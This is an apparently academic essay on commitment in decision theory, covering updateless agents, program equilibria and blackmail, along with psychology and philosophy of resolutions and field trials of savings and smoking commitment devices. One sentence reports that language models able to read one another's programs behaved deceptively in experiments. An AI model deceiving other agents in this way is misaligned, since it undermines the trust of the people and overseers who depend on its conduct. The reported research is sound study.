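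In the blackmail case, suppose the victim thinks it equally likely that 1% or 15% of blackmailers have committed to making their threats regardless, and that the others predict her choice perfectly. If she commits to refusing now, her average cost is 0.08 × $1,000 = $80, which is better than paying $100. If she finds out the true share first, she can refuse if it is 1%, which costs $10 on average, and pay if it is 15%, which costs $100. Waiting then costs her $55 on average. But if there is a chance w that the blackmailer commits while she is finding out, so that she has to pay him $100, the average cost of waiting is $55(1 − w) + $100w. This is less than $80 if w is below about 56%.

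Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. In his view, learning something just means responding to it as one's past self would have wanted. Information could then harm the agent only if someone else punished it for knowing, and that person should lose by doing so. The researcher agreed that such an agent can safely learn anything. But it must still decide in advance which discoveries will affect its actions, and agents with different starting beliefs may make incompatible decisions about this. The researcher also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because it makes everyone better both at cooperating and at finding ways to get a larger share.

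*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) takes up the conflict with learning and defends a modified theory. In Demski's example, a counterfactual mugger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. The odds before the toss never change, so an updateless agent pays for ever. After a hundred weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it has always known didn't happen.

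In another of Demski's examples, the agent initially thought it had a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act on present evidence. It now knows that it lives on Earth, but it still refuses to pay the mugger because the lizards would have rewarded it for that policy. An updateless victim could likewise pay every blackmailer because her original beliefs included some far-fetched world where people get rewarded for paying.

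Demski therefore considers a compromise in which the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. The agent would eventually stop paying for the old coin toss. But this could help a patient blackmailer. If he leaves his demand open for long enough, the victim will eventually choose using beliefs that include the threat, and she will pay.

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that an agent that updates in this way would have a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski answers that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure. He also thinks people don't know which starting beliefs to use, so they should revise them as they learn. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents that follow versions of updateless decision theory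 stay as they are.

### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent may also commit before it has thought of every possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) discusses a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy. She loses nothing if he swerves, 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she won't, so she commits to driving straight on. When she then sees him drive straight on too, it occurs to her for the first time that he may be "crazy", meaning that he drives straight on whatever her policy is.

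A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan and risk the crash. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to a crazy driver at the start, had it thought of one, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. For Alice, driving straight has an expected loss of 10 times that probability and swerving has a loss of 1, so she should swerve if the probability is above 1/10. Multiplying these payoffs by $100 gives the blackmail case with perfect predictors. A victim who committed to refuse without considering stubborn blackmailers should therefore drop the commitment if she now thinks she should have expected more than 10% of blackmailers to be stubborn.

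An open-minded agent can be manipulated. A normal predictor who knows how Alice thinks can drive straight on to make her consider that the driver might be crazy, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the policy it now thinks would have been best from the start and be safe from such manipulation. They prefer to accept some manipulation. A blackmailer could use the same trick by acting as if he didn't care what happened to him, which is one of the methods Ellsberg described in 1959.

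### Commitments that depend on the other side's

An agent can also make its commitment depend on what the other party commits to. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work when the players in a game submit programs that can read one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

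Tennenholtz proved that players can reach any feasible outcome in this way if it gives each player at least the payoff that the others could hold that player down to. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for two-person games with voluntary commitments that depend on one another, and avoids the circularity that such commitments often involve.

These theorems help less with blackmail than with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the victim responds sensibly, the blackmailer can make her lose at most $100, and the most she can do to him is keep him from gaining anything. The theorems therefore rule out his releasing the letter, but they allow him to leave her alone or her to pay. Both of these outcomes were already stable without conditional commitments, and the theorems don't determine which will occur.

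Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile, because two slightly different versions of the cooperating program defect against each other. Cooper and colleagues describe a sturdier program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. With ε at 5%, two such programs go through an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates without running another simulation, and then all the others cooperate too. This avoids the endless loop that arose in the argument about the mayor. The original version fails with three or more players, because each simulation tends to start more than one new one. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers.

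*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extend such commitments to agents with private information, who can commit to revealing it on certain conditions. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models that could read one another's programs behaved deceptively as well as cooperatively in experiments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests, among other things, whether vague terms make enforcement fail. Its language models negotiate contracts that either a program enforces automatically or a judge interprets from the negotiation itself.

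Under a proposal known as the boomerang protocol, everyone would register commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and no commitment would bind until a fixed time had passed. Before then, each party would secretly decide whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment. A party that committed later could make its decision depend on that of a party that committed earlier, but not the reverse.

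In the proposal's example, Alice commits to driving straight in a game of Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. If they crash, each loses 100. Under the protocol, Bob can withdraw if Alice confirms, so he swerves and loses 20 while she gains 10. An added rule would let them use the delay to find a better outcome. For example, both could stop, and Bob could admit that Alice is braver and pay her 1, leaving her with 11 and him with −1.

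The protocol prevents crashes but still favors whoever commits first. If the crime boss registered his commitment a second before the mayor registered hers, she would be expected to withdraw. The protocol also works only if people can't easily bind themselves outside the system, and the proposal describes this as probably its hardest problem.

### Whether to commit at all

Despite these difficulties, making a commitment can be better than avoiding commitments altogether. A victim who never commits still has a policy that others can predict, which is to pay whenever someone makes a credible threat. Every blackmailer who can predict her will take $100. If fewer than 10% of blackmailers are stubborn and the rest predict perfectly, she does better by committing to refuse. Avoiding commitment makes sense only if predictions are poor or stubborn opponents are common.

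There is a better case for committing late. In the earlier example, it was worth waiting to learn how many blackmailers were stubborn unless the chance of being forestalled was above 56%. Kokotajlo has suggested a limited early commitment that would make waiting safer. An agent could commit to not thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way of bargaining. It could then keep learning about other things without giving anyone leverage over it.

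Conditional commitments need more care because they can reward the wrong behavior. "I will cooperate if you do" rewards the other party for something the agent wants, but "I will refuse unless you have committed to threatening me regardless" rewards a blackmailer for making that commitment. The victim can avoid this by making her commitment depend on something he can't change, such as how much harm the letter would do. If his predictions are 99% accurate, she should commit to refusing a demand for $100 whenever the letter's release would cost her less than $9,900. He could also use this limit to decide which secrets are worth looking for.

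## Why humans keep resolutions and rules

People lack the stable preferences and flawless judgement that let a lone idealised agent do without commitments. A smoker who resolved at breakfast to quit may badly want a cigarette by evening and wrongly persuade herself that one will do no harm.

Because of these failings, people often need a commitment when breaking it only seems to have higher expected utility. This also weakens the mirror argument, according to which a commitment changes nothing because an agent needs it only when breaking it does have higher expected utility. If the smoker has misjudged the cigarette, keeping her resolution maximises expected utility, so it is not an exception to the rule of maximising expected utility.

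### Preferences that shift and shift back

Someone on a coffee break can watch no television, one episode of a series or two. Two episodes would leave her too little time to finish her work. Her preferences change during the break and then change back:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |
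| After the second episode | One episode | None | Two episodes |

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) asks whether a person who simply wants to do well by her own preferences has reason to stop after watching one episode of a show. At every moment she prefers one episode to none, but if she foresees that one will lead to two, she will watch none. If her preferences at the moment of choice set the standard, it is hard to see why she should stop after one. Gauthier once suggested that she follow the preferences she still has about other days, since even after the first episode she wants to watch only one tomorrow. But she would prefer a different rule, which allows a second episode today and forbids it on every other day.

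The paper's preferred answer is that her momentary preference may not reflect what she really wants. If all along she wants to finish her work more than she wants to watch television, then stopping is the best means to her ends and needs no special defence. This fits many temptations that people later regret giving in to. But the later preference isn't always the mistaken one. In a case the paper takes from Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did.

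### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed that people resist such reversals by treating each choice as a precedent. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, start from experiments suggesting that people and animals discount a delayed reward roughly as follows:

value = A / (1 + kD).

A is what the reward would be worth without delay, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, so as a small reward gets close, it can become worth more than a larger, later one. The pattern also appears in pigeons. Some that always chose a little food immediately over more food later would, ahead of time, peck a key that removed the smaller option.

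The slow fall over long delays matters when choices come in a series. Suppose a dieter decides every Friday evening whether to order a takeaway. The takeaway is worth 40 to her at once, and skipping it is worth 100 on Sunday, when she will feel better for it. If k is 1 per day, skipping it is worth 100/3 = 33.3 on Friday, so she orders. But next Friday's takeaway is worth only 40/8 = 5 to her now, while skipping that one is worth 100/10 = 10. If she had to decide several Fridays together, the totals would be:

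| Fridays decided together | Order every time | Skip every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 49.5 | 53.4 |

With three or more Fridays in the bundle, she prefers to skip the takeaway on all of them. Bundling would not help someone who discounted at a constant rate. If the takeaway was worth a fifth more than skipping it this Friday, it would be worth a fifth more on every other Friday too, so any bundle of takeaways would also be worth a fifth more than skipping them all.

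Experiments support this prediction. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had college students choose between a smaller reward and a larger, later one once a week for five weeks. The students favoured the larger reward more when a single choice settled all five weeks. Suggesting that today's choice might predict later ones had a weaker effect in the same direction. Ainslie and Monterosso ran a similar test on eight rats, and all of them tolerated more delay when one choice settled three trials.

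A dieter has no experimenter to tie her Fridays together. According to Ainslie and Monterosso, self-prediction does this instead, because her best evidence of what she will do next Friday is what she does tonight. Skipping the takeaway tonight costs her 40 − 33.3 = 6.7. Skipping the next three as well, rather than ordering them, would be worth 10.6 to her now. If skipping tonight's raises her chance of skipping each of those by x, she should hold out when

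10.6x > 6.7, or x > 63%.

Suppose she thinks she is 90% likely to skip later takeaways if she skips this one, and 10% likely if she orders it. Then x is 80% and she holds out. If she lapses one week, she may trust herself less afterwards and lower the 90% to 60%. That makes x only 50%, so the following Friday she orders again. So one lapse can put the whole series at risk, even though the takeaway itself does little harm.

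Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate the role of prediction by imagining an angel who visits a smoker trying to quit. If the angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, refusing a cigarette today seems pointless. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one more cigarette seems harmless. The smoker has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is in doubt.

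They present this as a hypothesis, and they think controlled experiments probably can't observe the inner process. The bundling results show that people judge a series differently from its members, but only the effect of the suggestion, which was smaller, bears directly on whether people treat their own choices as precedents.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a different objection, which also applies to McClennen's resolute choice. If the self who faces the temptation is a separate agent, she never agreed to any bargain. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. If she is the same agent and has changed her mind, keeping the bargain is like helping a neighbour who no longer wants help. This objection counts against asking tonight's dieter to repay her earlier self. But on Ainslie's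 account she holds out for the sake of the later Fridays, which she still cares about, and not to repay anyone. She would still most like to order tonight without setting a precedent.

### Judgement that shifts with the temptation

Temptation can also change what people believe. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that it normally works this way. Most smokers who give in have come to think, by the time they light up, that smoking tonight is all right. As Liberman explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton traces this partly to self-prediction. The smoker expects to give in, dislikes the thought of doing what she believes is wrong, and relieves the discomfort by changing that belief.

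Once the smoker's judgement has shifted, it can't help her resist. Holton therefore described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one not to smoke and another not to let the first be deflected. If she doesn't reopen the question, her judgement has no chance to shift. Keeping the resolution takes willpower, which Holton regarded as a skill or perhaps a separate faculty that tires with use and grows stronger with practice.

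Holton argues that people can rationally refuse to reconsider a resolution, even when they refuse because they would change their minds. If their judgement is unreliable under temptation, it is rational for them to have a tendency not to reconsider at such times, and also rational to act on that tendency in a particular case. The resolute smoker also never acts against her present belief about what is best, because that belief would change only on reconsideration, and she does not reconsider.

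Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, has less force against keeping resolutions. The hitchhiker at the cash machine knows that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer, whereas the smoker has good reason to think that any argument she comes up with for smoking tonight will be a bad one. An idealised agent has no such reason to distrust its own arguments, so Holton's defence does not extend to it.

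Michael Bratman, whose work on intention Holton built on, defended resolutions while allowing the person to reconsider them. On his account, someone whose ranking has changed can still rationally keep to her plan if she expects to be glad afterwards that she did, and to regret it if she doesn't. The television viewer meets this condition because her original preferences return after the break. An agent in the toxin puzzle doesn't meet it, because once it has the million, it has no reason to regret not drinking the toxin. Bratman can therefore defend ordinary resolutions without concluding that idealised agents should drink the toxin.

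The weakness of Bratman's account is that a smoker whose craving leads her to believe that one cigarette is harmless can also come to believe that she won't regret it. Holton's smoker avoids this by not asking. But if she has already begun to wonder, Holton's account gives her little help, while Bratman's at least directs her attention to how she will feel tomorrow.

Liberman argues that Holton's second intention fails for the same reason as the first. Her argument concerns someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts and then sees one:

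1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can make sense of eating it only if she does so on purpose, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't rationally intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her original intention, and therefore to reconsider it.
4. She can't rationally reconsider that intention while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up the second intention as well.

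The pressure is as strong at the last step as at the first. A third intention to protect the second would not help, because the same reasoning would apply to it. Willpower would not help either, since Liberman sees no reason why a person should have more of it for one intention than for the other when both serve the same goal. She grants that people with such resolutions sometimes hold out, but thinks they must then be relying on something else.

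In her own account, a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it. People often act against their desires without being irrational, as when they file their taxes, so a reason to reconsider is not automatically a reason to drop the desire not to. Desires also vary in strength, so someone who cares little about staying sober at a party may give in to a bland lager, while someone who cares a great deal can turn down an excellent beer.

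Holton could reply that a resolute person never starts on these steps. Liberman cites Sarah Paul's answer that being tempted by a glass of wine already involves considering whether to drink it. That seems true of strong temptations, though people let many weaker ones pass without deliberating. Liberman's proposal also has a difficulty. If it is rational to act against the desire not to reconsider, a tempted person can reconsider without first giving up that desire, so the desire can't prevent her from reconsidering, even though it gives her a reason to hold out.

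### Two diners and a bright line

Even someone who faces no temptation may find it too much work to judge every case. A recent online essay compares two diners, Mary and Jane, who share the same values: both enjoy meat and object to paying for factory farming, but not to eating meat itself. Mary judges each meal separately. At a restaurant, she would need to know who supplies the meat, how they treat the animals, how much of her money will reach them and whether her order will affect what the restaurant buys. When a friend offers her the rest of his steak, she has to work out whether accepting will lead him to order more next time. Jane eats no animal products, so she only needs to know what is in the dish.

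An idealised agent would do better Mary's way, because it would work out the answers instantly and eat the steak when doing so was harmless. Mary does badly because she lacks the time and information, and because some of the people who could inform her have something to sell.

Suppose Jane and Mary are each offered 100 meat dishes a year, 10 of which would support no cruelty. By each woman's own values, eating one of those 10 is worth 1 and eating one of the other 90 is worth −5. Jane refuses every dish and gives up 10 units of harmless pleasure. Mary can have those 10 units, but she ends up worse off than Jane if she mistakenly accepts more than two of the other 90, even before counting the effort of deciding.

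Mary's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Kant observed that people who do wrong seldom reject the moral rule, and instead allow themselves an exception just this once. Mary has to look for such exceptions at every meal, while she is hungry and the food is in front of her, and each one she finds makes the next seem easier to justify. If a rule allows justified exceptions, an idealised agent makes only those, but a person makes every exception that seems justified at the time. The worry that exceptions would overwhelm a rule is therefore more pressing for people.

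A bright line is a rule that leaves no room for argument about whether someone has broken it, which makes exceptions harder to excuse. Ainslie and Monterosso hold that a personal rule can enforce itself only if each case gives a plain yes or no. "No meat" does this, unlike "no meat unless it is harmless". A vague rule lets a dieter hope that she can order a takeaway tonight without setting a precedent. If her rule is "no takeaways" and she orders one, she can't pretend next Friday that she kept it. A rule can include an exception and still be clear. "No cake except on birthdays" is nearly as clear as "no cake", because the date determines when the exception applies.

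Jane's rule also makes her an easier guest, since her hosts know what to cook. Even an idealised agent without human weaknesses can gain from being predictable, as Schelling's kidnapping victim would have.

### Whether to rely on resolve

If rational agents can be resolute, as Andreou argues, people may need commitment devices only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve. One of her examples is a young worker who wants a comfortable retirement. A single small contribution makes almost no difference, so on each payday she would rather spend the money and leave the saving to her future selves. Yet she would rather save every time than never save. If she resolved to save and kept her resolution, she would not need a commitment device.

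Whether people can do this reliably is partly a question of fact. The worker in Collins's example, who wants a jacket, gets 22.5 if she saves without help and 15 if she starts saving and then gives in. Putting the jacket on lay-by is worth 21.5. If r is the probability that she keeps a resolution to save, relying on it is better when

22.5r + 15(1 − r) > 21.5, or r > 87%.

Many people know from experience that they keep such resolutions less often than that, so for them the fee is worth paying. Trials of commitment devices have since measured how much savers and smokers gain from them. Andreou also warns that a person's failure to use a device doesn't show that she never cared about the goal, since good devices can be hard to find and a habitual procrastinator may put off looking for them.

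The calculation treats the worker's own later choice as a risk, like bad weather. Some philosophers object that a person who asks how likely she is to keep her word is evading a decision that is hers to make. White disagrees in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. Someone can accept full responsibility for what she does next month and still doubt that deciding today will settle it.

White's main example is a phone call on Mother's Day. The best thing would be to call one's mother and be kind, but past calls have ended in cruel remarks. An email would be a little cold but safe. If a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20, and the chance of cruelty is p, then calling is better when

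10(1 − p) − 20p > 4, or p < 20%.

White accepts that a high enough risk justifies the email, but he doesn't think expected value always gives the right answer. In one example, Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret. He knows he is bad at keeping secrets and will probably let it out one day, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. A dieter similarly reasons that her diet will fail within weeks, so she may as well enjoy the pizza. If their predictions are right, both do better by giving in now than by giving in later with nothing to show for it. White calls this acquiescing in a fault rather than coping with it.

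White distinguishes the cases by the reasons for the second-best act. The email spares the mother's feelings, which is also why a kind call would be best. Pierre wants to be popular, but loyalty to his friend had already outweighed that. White therefore proposes that if the best course of action requires someone to set a reason aside, predicting that they won't take that course doesn't make the reason count again. If an email is attractive partly because it frees the afternoon, and a good son would have given up the afternoon to call, the free time shouldn't count towards the 4.

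An idealised agent would seldom need White's rule, because it does not expect its own will to fail. For humans, the rule excludes a common excuse but still allows precautions. The worker who chooses lay-by satisfies the rule, because she pays the fee to get the jacket, and getting the jacket is also the reason saving unaided would be best. She would fail it if she spent her money at once because she would only weaken next month, since her reason would then be the pleasure of spending, which saving required her to give up.

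In another of White's cases, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack, because she will probably relapse and the pack would then save her $10. White thinks she should throw it away, though he isn't sure this requires a further rule. If quitting is worth $20,000 to her and throwing the pack away raises her chance of success by one percentage point, doing so is worth $200, far more than the $10 she might save. On Ainslie's account, keeping the cigarettes might do further harm if she takes it as a sign that she expects to fail.

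### What firm rules cost

The features that make rules effective against temptation also cause harm. When a choice matters mainly as a precedent, people may stop attending to its own value. Ainslie and Monterosso describe how this makes people rigid. A dieter who is unsure whether a sandwich broke her rule may refuse harmless food for fear of later counting it as a lapse. Because rules work best on things that are easy to count, they also favour money and weight over moods and friendships. A strict rule about thrift can lead to miserliness, and one about food to anorexia.

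Lapses do more damage under a rule, as the dieter's falling confidence showed. A person may protect the rest of the rule by deciding that she can't control herself in one kind of situation, such as once she has started on a box of doughnuts. But she then expects to fail whenever that situation arises, and so has little reason to try. She also has a motive not to notice her lapses. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to a country that has threatened war if a certain event occurs. When it does occur, the country may pretend not to have seen it, to avoid both fighting and losing credibility. In the same way, money disappears from strict budgets, and people who believe they hardly eat gain weight.

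People can also keep a bad rule for too long. If breaking any rule lowers a person's confidence in all her rules, she has a reason to keep even one that no longer helps her. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that some people keep bingeing because it relieves them from rules that are too narrow. An alcoholic who is stiff and joyless when sober may be better off in the long run drinking occasionally than never relaxing the rules, though better rules would be the best remedy.

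Firmness can also lead people to ignore new information. Liberman argues that people have reason to stick to a resolution only to the extent that it is a good one to have. On this view, a strong general reason to stick to resolutions would make people too slow to abandon those that no longer make sense. A runner who has resolved to train every morning should stop if she feels a sharp pain in her shin, but not because she is cold and tired, which she expected when she made the resolution.

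When a runner finds a reason to skip a run she resolved to do, a workable test is whether she would have made an exception for it if she had thought of it when she resolved. This resembles the open-minded agent's question about what it should have believed at the start. An idealised agent could apply the test correctly at any time, but a runner lying in a warm bed may decide that a faint ache is an injury. She can guard against this by deciding on the exceptions the night before, or by letting a doctor or training partner judge the ache.

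## What trials of commitment devices have found

Someone who doubts she will keep a resolution can pay for a device that holds her to it, as Collins's worker does when she puts a jacket on lay-by. In that example the device always works. Since the early 2000s economists have tested how well such devices work in practice. They typically offer a device to people chosen at random, then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, with a similar group who received none. Looking only at those who accepted would be misleading, because they may already have been keener to save or quit a habit.

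Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, distinguish hard commitments, which carry real penalties, from soft ones, whose penalties are only psychological. A savings account whose holder forfeits interest after missing a deposit is a hard commitment, and an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. They add that the same arrangement can be a commitment device for one person and not for another. One shopper buys small packets of crisps to limit how many she eats, and another buys them because they are easier to carry. Researchers see the purchase but not the motive, which makes the trials harder to interpret.

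### Locked savings accounts

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former customers. They randomly assigned about half to be offered a new account. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, but except in an emergency, customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Half of the remaining customers received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the others received no visit.

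The bank made the offer to 710 people, and 202 of them (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among everyone assigned to the offer than among people who received no visit, a difference of about 80% of what they had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, and the 288-peso difference from people who had received only encouragement could easily be due to chance. The results are clearer for the share of people whose savings increased, a measure that gives less weight to a few large savers. That share was 10 percentage points higher among people assigned to the offer than among those without a visit, and about 6 points higher than among those who received only encouragement.

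Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit, since the lock prevented withdrawals but did nothing to make people deposit more. The 62 customers who chose a target amount could not withdraw their money until they reached it, and only six had done so after a year. Those who chose a date had only to wait for it. Of the 110 whose date had passed, 109 left their savings in the account, perhaps because they were satisfied with it or had little to withdraw.

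Ashraf and colleagues also looked for the preference reversals that Strotz's theory predicts. They asked people to choose between hypothetical sums paid now or in a month, and then between sums paid in six months or seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. For men the difference was only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

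A locked account can also protect money from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, when the bank offered them an account of their own. Some of these women may have wanted to restrain their husbands more than their own later selves.

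### Deposits that smokers forfeit

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a deposit against smoking with 2,000 smokers recruited on the streets of Mindanao. They offered some of the smokers an account that paid no interest, where they could deposit their cigarette money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Smokers got all their money back if they passed and lost it all to charity if they failed. A second group received cards with frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, and a control group received only leaflets.

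Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos over six months, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Giné and colleagues relied mainly on a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the analysis treated people who never took the test. The effect was large in relative terms, since the control group's pass rate was only about 9% to 15%. The cards had no detectable effect.

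Two thirds of the clients failed the six-month test and lost an average of 277 pesos. Those who passed had saved nearly four times as much. Larger stakes may work better, or people who were managing to quit may have kept paying in. Some clients who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes, so the money they lost was not necessarily wasted.

At 12 months, 14 of the 29 clients who had passed at six months passed again, and seven of the 54 who had failed now passed. These 21 people were 2.7% of all the smokers who received the offer. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, they can't account for the whole 3.4-point effect. The rest must come from chance, which is quite possible with estimates this imprecise, or from an effect of the offer on people who turned it down. Two clients who had quit said in interviews that they had been ready to stop and would have done so eventually.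 Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

### Penalties that are too small

An account that requires regular deposits avoids the main weakness of the locked accounts. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested one with another bank on Mindanao. The 913 participants were mostly women who managed a low-income household's budget and expected a large expense, such as school fees. Almost everyone the bank reached drew up a savings plan and received a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. The bank then offered half of the participants a contract to deposit a fixed sum every week or fortnight. Clients chose their own penalty, which had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on their goal. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and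 returned any remaining savings. The bank offered another quarter of the participants a locked account instead, and the rest were the control group.

Of the people offered the instalment contract, 27% accepted. By their goal dates, about four months later, everyone offered the contract, including those who declined, had on average saved 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, which averaged 27 pesos. Of those offered the locked account, 42% accepted, and the offer increased average savings by 148 pesos.

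But 55% of the instalment clients defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage, without building the savings they had signed up for. More than half of the defaulters stopped immediately after the opening deposit.

John explains these defaults with a model in which people know that they favour the present but underestimate how much. Suppose that saving costs a woman 800 pesos this month and brings her a benefit worth 1,000 next month. When the time comes, she will value that benefit at half its worth, so saving will feel like a loss of 300 pesos. But she expects to value it at 70%, which would make saving feel like a loss of only 100. She therefore chooses a penalty of 110 pesos, thinking it will be enough to make her save.

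| Penalty | Saving, as she sees it then | Spending, as she sees it then | What she does | Gain or loss, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −300 | 0 | Spends | 0 |
| 110 pesos | −300 | −110 | Spends and pays the penalty | −110 |
| 350 pesos | −300 | −350 | Saves | +200 |

A device that is too weak leaves a saver worse off than having none. She can't solve this just by choosing a huge penalty, because something other than temptation might stop her from saving. If there is a 10% chance that illness will prevent her from saving, a penalty of 2,000 pesos costs her 200 on average, more than the 180 she can expect to gain by saving when she is well. If she knows that only a very large penalty would make her save, she may sensibly refuse the contract.

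Most clients in the trial either stopped immediately or finished their plans. Bad luck could also cause defaults, but those would have been spread across the savings period. Eighty percent of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

John measured how well people knew themselves by asking them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers, valid for two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose other answers showed a bias towards the present, those who expected more temptation were less likely to accept the contract, but those who did accept it chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the model, though the measure is rough. People who showed the bias in choices about money did not generally expect more temptation than others.

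The contract can benefit clients on average even if most of them lose by it. With a default rate of 55% and a penalty of 200 pesos, defaults cost an average of 110 pesos per client. Clients gain on average if finishing is worth more than 110 ÷ 0.45 = 244 pesos to each of the 45% who finish, assuming they would not have saved otherwise. For someone deciding whether to sign, the average matters less than how likely she is to default.

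John collected figures from other studies showing how often people who accept a commitment follow it through:

| Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of these who followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bets on losing weight | Not measured | 20% | $143 on average |
| Doctor's visits for high blood pressure, paid for in advance | About 14% | 34% attended at least one | 90–135 rupees |
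| Pledge never to go 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Payment that depends on a sobriety test | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Pay cut for data-entry workers who miss a target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

The data-entry workers did best. They faced a large penalty, set by their employer, and chose cautious targets for themselves.

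### Why so few people pay for commitment

Most people in the Philippine trials turned the devices down, and few people buy them outside such trials. Laibson, in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), found this surprising, since economists had long expected people who favour the present to want commitment. He suggested three reasons: commitment takes away flexibility, people underestimate their bias, and devices take money or effort to set up.

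In his model, a woman has one task to do, such as filling in a pension form. Each day that she leaves it undone costs her $5. The effort of doing it also varies, since she is busier on some days than others, and she learns each day's effort cost only that morning. She values everything after today at 70%. If V is the total cost she expects when she starts afresh tomorrow, she does the task today when

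today's effort cost < 0.7 × ($5 + V).

Suppose the effort cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. She then does the task on the first day that the cost is below about $14.70. On average this costs her $7.34 in effort and $8.62 in delay, a total of $15.96. Someone with no bias would average $15, so procrastination costs her about $1. Committing to do the task on day one would raise her average cost to $20, because she could not wait for a day when it took less effort. Even a free deadline would therefore leave her about $4 worse off.

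Commitment is more useful when there is less to gain from waiting. If the effort cost always lies between $15 and $25, she has no really quiet days to wait for, but she still puts the task off too long.

| Range of the effort cost | Total cost if she stays free | Total cost with a deadline on day one | Gain from a free deadline | Gain she expects if she thinks she will use 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
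| $0 to $40 | $15.96 | $20 | −$4.04 | −$4.77 |
| $15 to $25 | $23.07 | $20 | $3.07 | $0.72 |

The last column shows the effect of partial self-knowledge. If she believes her future selves will value later costs at 85%, when they will actually value them at 70%, she expects to procrastinate less than she will, so the deadline seems worth only 72 cents. Arranging and enforcing it might cost her $5 in money and trouble, by Laibson's own rough estimate. At that price she should refuse the deadline even if she predicts her procrastination perfectly.

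He did not claim that commitment is never worth buying. His example is a single task with modest stakes, whereas a habit such as smoking can do far more harm. He also thought that free or nearly free devices might attract more people.

### Accepting a device without needing it

By this reasoning, few people should accept a contract under which they can lose money but never gain any. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered such contracts to 1,248 members of a gym in the midwestern United States. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. When the minimum was 8 visits, 64% preferred the conditional payment, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

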